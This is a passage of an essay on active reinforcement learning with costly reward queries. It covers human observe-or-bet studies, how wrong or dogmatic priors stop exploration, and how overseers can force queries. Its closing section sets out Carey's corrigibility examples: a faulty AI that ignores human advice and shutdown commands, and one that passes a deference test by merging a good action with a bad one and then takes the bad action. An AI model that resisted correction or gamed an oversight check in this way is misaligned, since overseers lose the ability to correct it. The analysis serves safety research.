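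People chose the better shape 87% of the time when its result would be visible, but only 66% of the time when it would be hidden, so they were giving up points to see results. Some of this was probably unnecessary, because the better shape was on the visible side in half of the trials. A player who always chose it would have seen plenty of results without giving up any points.

### Children, adults and trained networks

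Yiu and colleagues gave a short, 12-trial version of the observe-or-bet task to 75 children aged five to seven and to 60 adults. A kind character hid behind one of two doors. Finding it won a coin, and a wrong guess won and lost nothing. For a third of participants, the character was always behind the same door. For another third, it was behind one door 75% of the time, and for the rest, it was equally likely to be behind either. The odds never changed during a game.

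The best plan in the first two cases is to observe once, in the first trial, and bet on the door that won for the rest of the game. This wins 11 coins on average when the same door always wins, against 6 for guessing every time. When one door wins 75% of the time, it wins 6.9. When the doors are equally likely, each observation loses half a coin on average.

The researchers also trained five neural networks on the game, with odds anywhere from 50% to 100%. The networks didn't know the odds in a particular game, and had to work out a strategy from the coins they won over 500,000 training games. All of them learned to observe exactly once, at the start, and always to bet on the door they had seen pay. The odds never changed within a training game, so the networks had no reason to check again.

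Adults observed 1.15 times on average when the door was certain, 1.70 times at 75% and 1.35 times when the doors were equally likely. They varied widely, as 25 of the 60 adults never observed and 28 observed at least once after the first trial. Children averaged 1.88, 1.80 and 2.80 observations in the same conditions, and spread them over the game more than the adults did. The children's figures are less reliable because the averages, standard errors and test results are inconsistent. An average of 1.88 with a standard error of 0.25 is 3.5 standard errors above the ideal single observation, but the paper reports a test value of 1.32 and no significant difference. *Children prioritize purely exploratory actions in observe-vs.-bet tasks*, a 2023 workshop paper with data from 33 children, had also found that children observed significantly more than trained networks and near-optimal planners.

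The adults won 6.50 coins on average and the children 5.84. Guessing in every trial would win 6 on average, so the children gained little or nothing overall from observing. At 75%, children who had observed before betting chose the door with more evidence only 49% of the time, compared with 88% for adults who had observed.

### Error or expectation

People who expect the odds to change have a good reason to observe again, but not to spread their bets. Betting gives a player no information, even when the odds are changing, so each bet should go on the light that currently seems more likely. A player who hasn't observed for a long time may be nearly indifferent between the two lights, but splitting the bets still doesn't win more points. Splitting does make the result less variable, and Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be giving up some reward for this.

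Expecting change also can't explain why people observed when the doors were equally likely. They had been told that the winning door was always changing and that no one could predict it. Perhaps they didn't believe this, hoped to find a pattern, or just wanted to see. At 75% the instructions were less clear. People heard that one door was better but that it might "sometimes change". The researchers meant that the kind character would occasionally be behind the other door, but a player could easily have thought that the better door itself might change, which would make checking again sensible.

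People may also like observing for its own sake. Baribault, Ironside and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence accumulation or reinforcement learning?*, compared nine versions of the 2016 tally model with eight versions of a reinforcement-learning model, using choices from an observe-or-bet game with changing odds. A learning model that gives observing a high fixed value fit best. A player who followed this model would keep observing even if certain that the odds would never change.

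Navarro and Newell defend the people in their experiment on different grounds. They argue that nobody can be sure the odds are fixed, even if an experimenter says so. Missing a change is also worse than checking too often, so it is reasonable to act as if change were more common than it is. Their simulation supports this for a game in which the favoured light switches, because a player who misses the switch keeps betting on the wrong light and loses points in most of the remaining trials.

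How much worse that error is depends on the game. In the safe-arm example, if the arm never changes, an agent that queries every ten rounds loses 0.075 per round compared with one that stops. If the arm has a 10% reset chance, an agent that stops loses 0.088 per round compared with one that queries every ten. These losses are almost equal, so an agent that gives the two possibilities equal probability has only a slight reason to keep checking. If it overestimated the rate of change enough, it would stop querying and lose as much as the agent that never expected change.

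I think people return to observing partly because they expect change, since experience with changing machines altered when they chose to observe, even though the lights were the same. That expectation doesn't explain why they split their bets or observe outcomes that are pure chance. Because people may observe for different reasons, the task is also hard to use as a measure of character. *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures* uses a person's observations to measure how much they tend to explore, but a curious player, a forgetful one and one who expects change could all get the same score.

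The timing of a player's observations would distinguish strategy from a liking for watching better than the number of observations would. *Bipolar disorders and creativity* (2025) used games in which the favoured light switched once, somewhere between trials 15 and 35 of 50. A player who knew this would observe at the start, bet until about trial 15, check now and then until they found the switch, and never observe again. A player who just liked watching would have no reason to stop after finding it.

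## What a wrong prior does to the schedule

An agent that expects rewards to change spreads out its queries even in a bandit that never changes. If its prior covers only stationary bandits, it queries first and then stops, however wrong the prior's probabilities are. The proof by Schur and colleagues uses no prior, so the best schedule still puts the queries first when the prior is bad. A bad prior does change how long the agent queries, and can keep it from querying at all.

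In the safe-arm example, there are ten rounds and c = 0.5. The safe arm always gives 0.5, and the new arm either always gives 1 or always gives 0. So far the agent has considered these two possibilities equally likely. Now let p be the probability the agent assigns to the new arm being good, meaning that it gives 1. The agent can choose from three plans.

| Plan | Return if the new arm is good | Return if it is bad | Return the agent expects |
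|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull the safe arm | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Query the new arm once, then pull the better arm | 9.5 | 4 | 4 + 5.5p |
| Always pull the new arm without querying | 10 | 0 | 10p |

The query is the best plan only if p lies between 2/11 (about 0.18) and 8/9 (about 0.89).

An agent with p = 0.1 never asks. It earns 5, even if the new arm is good and a query would have led to 9.5. An agent with p = 0.95 doesn't ask either. It pulls the new arm in all ten rounds and earns 0 if the arm is bad.

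In an ordinary bandit, the second agent would see a reward of 0 in the first round and switch to the safe arm. The first agent would also start with the new arm, because without a query cost it expects 4.5 + 5.5 × 0.1 = 5.05 from trying it, against 5 from the safe arm. Only an agent with p below 1/11 would never try the new arm and so never find out that it is good. Feedback without a query cost therefore corrects too much optimism but not extreme pessimism, while in ARL neither error corrects itself.

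With T rounds and query cost c, the agent queries if

(2c + 1)/(T + 1) < p < 1 − 2c/(T − 1).

A longer task widens this range. The agent with p = 0.1 queries once T reaches 20, and with 1,000 rounds only an agent with p below 0.002 or above 0.999 would not query. A higher query cost c narrows the range. With ten rounds, it shrinks to the single point p = 0.5 at c = 2.25, and above that cost the agent never queries, whatever its prior.

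If p is exactly 0, no horizon is long enough. When the arm is in fact good, statisticians call such a prior misspecified because it gives the truth no probability. A prior that gives the truth a small probability is only badly calibrated, and in this example a long enough task makes up for it.

### A correct prior can still end on the wrong arm

A correct prior guarantees the best average result over many bandits, but not a good result in each one. In the example with a known arm at 0.7 and a new arm with a Beta(1,1) prior, suppose there are 50 rounds and c = 0.1. If the agent queries the new arm and sees a failure, there is still a 9% chance (0.3²) that the new arm is better than the known one.

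The agent should still give up on the new arm. When the new arm is better, it is better by 0.1 on average, so perfect knowledge would add only 0.009 in each later round, or about 0.43 over the remaining rounds. Another query would lose 0.47 immediately. But if the new arm's success rate is really 0.9, it has a 10% chance of failing on the first pull. The agent then gives up and loses 0.2 in each of the other 49 rounds, 9.8 in total, even though it made no mistake, and it never finds out about the loss.

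*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, a 2019 survey, lists the belief that the Bayes-optimal design is simply optimal among the myths of the field, and shows that other designs achieve more successes in some scenarios.

Economists call this outcome incomplete learning and have studied it since Rothschild (1974). His paper, *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treats a shop's choice of price as a bandit. According to the American Economic Association's *Michael Rothschild, Distinguished Fellow 2005*, he showed that a firm that experiments optimally may still settle on the "wrong" price and never learn from its mistake. Rothschild's firm sees every sale without paying. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved under general conditions that the agent's beliefs converge in the long run, though not always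 to the truth. Complete learning is optimal only in some cases.

In these models the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose feedback is free in the example with the known arm at 0.7, the task never ends, and the discount factor is 0.95. The agent tries the new arm in the first round. If it sees a failure, trying the arm again would lose 0.37 immediately, while perfect knowledge of the arm would add only 0.009 × 19 = 0.17 over all future rounds. The agent therefore never pulls the arm again, even though it has unlimited time. According to the 2019 survey, this kind of incomplete learning depends on the discounting, and Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding rule without discounting learns completely.

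Discounting has the same effect in the safe-arm example with a query cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three plans have the same values as they do with ten rounds, so an agent with p = 0.1 never asks, no matter how many rounds it plays.

In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2020) list reasons why a rational agent might stop experimenting. One is that even the smallest experiment may have a minimum cost, as in ARL, where every query costs at least c. Another is that the action that looks best may be uninformative. They prove that this can trap even an agent that cares about the future, if it discounts heavily enough.

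Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give an example of an uninformative action. A seller knows that customers follow one of two demand curves. At price x, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9x under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3x under the second. At a price of 1 both probabilities are 0.5, so the seller learns nothing about which curve is right from whether a customer buys. A seller who gives the second curve a probability of 2/3, and considers only the next sale, will choose this price, and its belief will never change. It earns an average of 0.5 per customer, while the best price would earn 0.544 under the first curve or 0.533 under the second.

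The remedy is to have the seller avoid prices from which it learns nothing. Two versions of the seller's rule that do this keep its total expected loss below a fixed amount, however many customers come. The seller loses little by doing this because its best price under either curve also shows which curve is right. In ARL, by contrast, pulling an arm without seeing its reward is always better by c in the present round than pulling it and seeing the reward, so the agent never learns as a side effect of earning reward.

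An agent that never experiments can settle on the wrong arm even when feedback is free. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a "greedy" rule that always pulls the arm with the best average so far. If the best arm gives a 0 at first and another gives a 1, the rule never returns to the best arm. With two arms whose success chances are 0.2 and 0.8, each pulled once at the start, this happens 4% of the time. The paper reports that some chance of such a failure is typical of ordinary bandits. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) extends these failures to Bayesian agents that act greedily on their posteriors, as an ARL agent does after its last query.

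### Priors that rule out exploration

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a prior can be unsafe even if it gives every possibility some weight, so that enough evidence could change the agent's mind. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is Bayesian and maximises its expected discounted reward, and its prior gives positive probability to every environment that a computer could simulate.

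For any policy that a program can carry out, such as "always pull the first arm", Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves exactly as the agent's original prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, the reward is 0 forever after, which they call hell. They then make a new prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2, for a small ε. As shares of the total, these are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

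While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so their weights stay the same. If it deviates, it assigns probability 1/(1 + ε) to getting no reward. Even if the original mixture then predicted the highest possible reward, 1 in every round, deviating would be worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects a value above ε from it.

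With ε = 0.01, the agent assigns about 99% probability to hell. It will stay on any arm it expects to average more than 0.01 per round, even if another arm would give 1 every time. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and write that it can prevent a Bayesian agent from taking "a single exploratory action".

Unlike such an agent, the one with p = 0.1 in the safe-arm example begins to ask when the task is long enough. A wasted query loses it 1 unit however many rounds remain, while the possible gain grows with every remaining round. A step into hell loses all the remaining reward, so extra rounds raise the possible loss as much as the possible gain. In a stationary bandit, no pull can harm the other arms, so a prior that covers only such bandits can't include this threat. Leike and Hutter mention a similar exception for environments in which the agent can always get back to any state.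 There, if the agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually does as well as the best policy.

AIXI comes to predict the rewards of its own behaviour correctly because it sees them, so it stays wrong only about actions it doesn't take. An ARL agent stops seeing its rewards once it stops querying, so it can also stay wrong about the actions it does take. The agent with p = 0.95 expects a total of 9.5 from the new arm, gets 0 if the arm is bad, and doesn't notice.

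The usual remedy is to add exploration that the prior doesn't recommend. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one way. Thompson sampling alone never queries in ARL, so the added exploration would have to include queries. Leike and Hutter warn that forced exploration can be dangerous. An agent that explores enough to overcome any prior must sometimes take actions it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful, and it may enter a trap it can't leave.

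### How much a wrong prior loses

Most errors in a prior are less dramatic. Suppose an agent meets many new arms in separate ten-round tasks and 60% of them are good. If it believes 30% are good, it loses nothing, because it would query with the correct prior too. If half are good and it believes 10% are, it never queries and earns 5 per task on average, while querying would have earned 6.75. In this example, the average loss is never more than ten times the error in p.

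*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) proves a general bound on the loss from a wrong prior in ordinary bandits. An agent using Thompson sampling earns at most about H²ε less than it would with the right prior, where H is the number of rounds and ε measures the distance between the two priors. For 100 rounds and ε = 0.0001, that is about 1 unit, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 1,000 units, far more than the agent could lose, so it is useful only for small errors.

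Large errors in the prior can lead to a loss in every round. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example with safe arms that succeed half the time and risky arms that are equally likely to have a success rate of 3/4 or 1/4. The agent's prior gives the 3/4 rate a probability of only 1/T², so the agent almost never tries a risky arm. Because the prior gets worse as T grows, the average loss per round stays above a fixed amount however long the task is. In the safe-arm example, p = 1/T² is likewise always too low for the agent to ask.

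A wrong prior does much less harm if it is wide. *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning* (Liu, Devraj and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that treats success-or-failure rewards as if they followed a bell curve. If its prior is wide enough, its extra regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, so the extra regret per round approaches zero as T grows.

In ARL, too, a missed query can lose more than an unnecessary one. In the ten-round example, an unnecessary query of a bad arm loses 1 unit compared with the safe arm, and a missed query of a good arm loses 4.5. With 1,000 rounds, the unnecessary query still loses 1, but the missed one loses 499.5. A designer who is unsure about the prior should therefore make it less confident when the task is long.

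The number of answers needed to change a confident agent's mind grows roughly with the logarithm of its confidence. Suppose a safe arm gives 0.5 and a new arm succeeds with probability 0.8 (good) or 0.2 (bad). Each success multiplies the odds that the new arm is good by four, and each failure divides them by four. An agent that initially gives the new arm a 1 in 1,000 chance of being good needs five more successes than failures before it prefers that arm. This takes about eight queries on average if the arm is good. An agent that starts at 1 in a million needs ten more successes than failures, which takes about 17 queries. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives a similar rule, in which the minimum exploration cost grows with the logarithm of the prior's confidence.

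That paper applies the rule to doses of the cancer drug 5-FU. Some patients lack DPD, the enzyme that breaks the drug down. A dosing model fitted to the general population without accounting for this deficiency would make wrong predictions about them with high confidence.

Eight queries is a small number, but with c = 0.5 the agent that starts with a prior of 1 in 1,000 won't make any of them in a task of fewer than 2,600 rounds. It expects perfect knowledge of the new arm to add only 0.0003 per round, and the first query to lose 0.8.

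If the prior is misspecified, more answers may not help. Suppose the agent is sure that the new arm's success chance is either 0.2 or 0.6, but it is really 0.45. Each success triples the odds of 0.6 and each failure halves them. The successes outweigh the failures in the long run, so the agent tends to grow surer of 0.6 as it queries, and after 500 queries it is almost always convinced. It then pulls the new arm instead of the safe one and loses 0.05 per round.

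Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show roughly that if such an agent keeps seeing outcomes, it can settle only on an action that is best under whichever of its hypotheses come closest to fitting that action's results. Pulling the new arm is such an action, since 0.6 comes closest to the results. The agent may also never settle. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, give an example with three actions in which a short-sighted agent's beliefs converge while a patient agent's do not. An ARL agent's beliefs always stop changing because it stops querying, but they may stop anywhere.

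Never asking can also turn out well, as it did in the chain test by Krueger and colleagues when each query cost 10. They attributed this to a difficult task and an optimistic prior, but reported no test with a different prior, so how much each contributed is unknown. The query cost alone may explain much of it. If the chain had two actions in each of its ten states and gave a reward of 1 at the end, querying each action 25 times in every state would have cost 5,000, more than the 4,096 a perfect agent could earn over the whole test.

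### Queries that the overseer imposes

An ARL agent asks only when it expects to gain from the answer, so it stops asking once it is confident, even if it is wrong. It therefore matters who decides when to ask if the person answering the queries is also responsible for the agent.

There is a good case for letting the agent decide when to ask. It asks selectively to save human effort, and if its beliefs are accurate, every extra query wastes c. Researchers have made a related argument about obedience. An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to follow their instructions, because instructions are evidence of what they want. On this view, an agent may ignore an instruction because it already knows better.

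Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this argument assumes the agent's beliefs are correct. In his example, an AI system chooses between a risky action worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one worth 1. The value of θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases a programming error flips a sign, so the system tries to maximise 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty system always prefers the risky action, whatever the human recommends, and loses 50 when θ is 1. The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, no advice from the human can make the average positive.

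A shutdown command doesn't help if the system may ignore it. If the designers hard-code the system to obey, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the system down if it does something else. This is worth 0.9 on average. Even this fails if the system finds a way to avoid the situation in which the command works.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that researchers disagree about whether an agent's freedom to deviate is desirable. The answer depends on how likely the agent's model is to be wrong, and in ARL we can quantify this.

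Suppose the agent in the ten-round example has p = 0.1 and the overseer thinks the new arm is good with probability r. If the overseer makes the agent query the new arm in the first round, the expected return is 4 + 5.5r, compared with 5 if the agent chooses for itself. The forced query therefore raises the expected return if r is above 2/11. It adds 1.75 if r = 0.5, and loses 0.45 if the overseer agrees with the agent that r = 0.1.

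The overseer has to choose the arm as well as the query. An agent with p = 0.1 pulls the safe arm, and checking that reward reveals nothing about the new one. An agent with p = 0.95 is already pulling the new arm, so one spot check of its normal behaviour is enough. The check costs 0.5 and is worthwhile if the overseer thinks the arm has more than a 1/9 chance of being bad. A single spot check can therefore catch an agent that is confidently doing something bad, but not one that has overlooked something better.

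Where rewards are noisy, a single forced query rarely changes the agent's mind. Take a task of 1,000 rounds and the agent that gives the 0.8 arm a probability of 1 in 1,000. Twenty forced queries lose 16 units if the arm is bad. If it is good, they convince the agent about 97% of the time and gain about 280 units. The overseer should therefore force the queries if it thinks the arm has more than about a 5% chance of being good. It should force them at the start, for the same reason that the agent's own queries come early.

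Forcing the agent to query may not correct a wrong prior. If the agent gives the truth a probability of 0, no answer can raise that probability. For example, if the agent considers only success chances of 0.2 and 0.6 possible when the true chance is 0.45, more answers push it towards the wrong arm.

Carey describes a failure of this kind in a method by Milli and colleagues, in which the system carries out the human's choices for a fixed number of steps. If its model predicted those choices well, the system then acts on its own. Otherwise, it defers to the human permanently. In Carey's counterexample, the system records a good action and a bad one as the same action, so it predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes the test, and then takes the bad action forever.

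He concludes that the safeguard should not depend on the prior. He proposes a small module that watches for shutdown commands, is simple enough for its designers to verify, and can override the rest of the system. The closest equivalent in ARL is a querying rule that uses no prior, such as Fixed-N. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and c = 1, an agent that trusts a uniform prior and queries both arms equally makes about 52 queries, while Fixed-N makes more than 3,100. Even without the cautious constant in Fixed-N, avoiding reliance on the prior would take more than five times as many queries as that agent makes.
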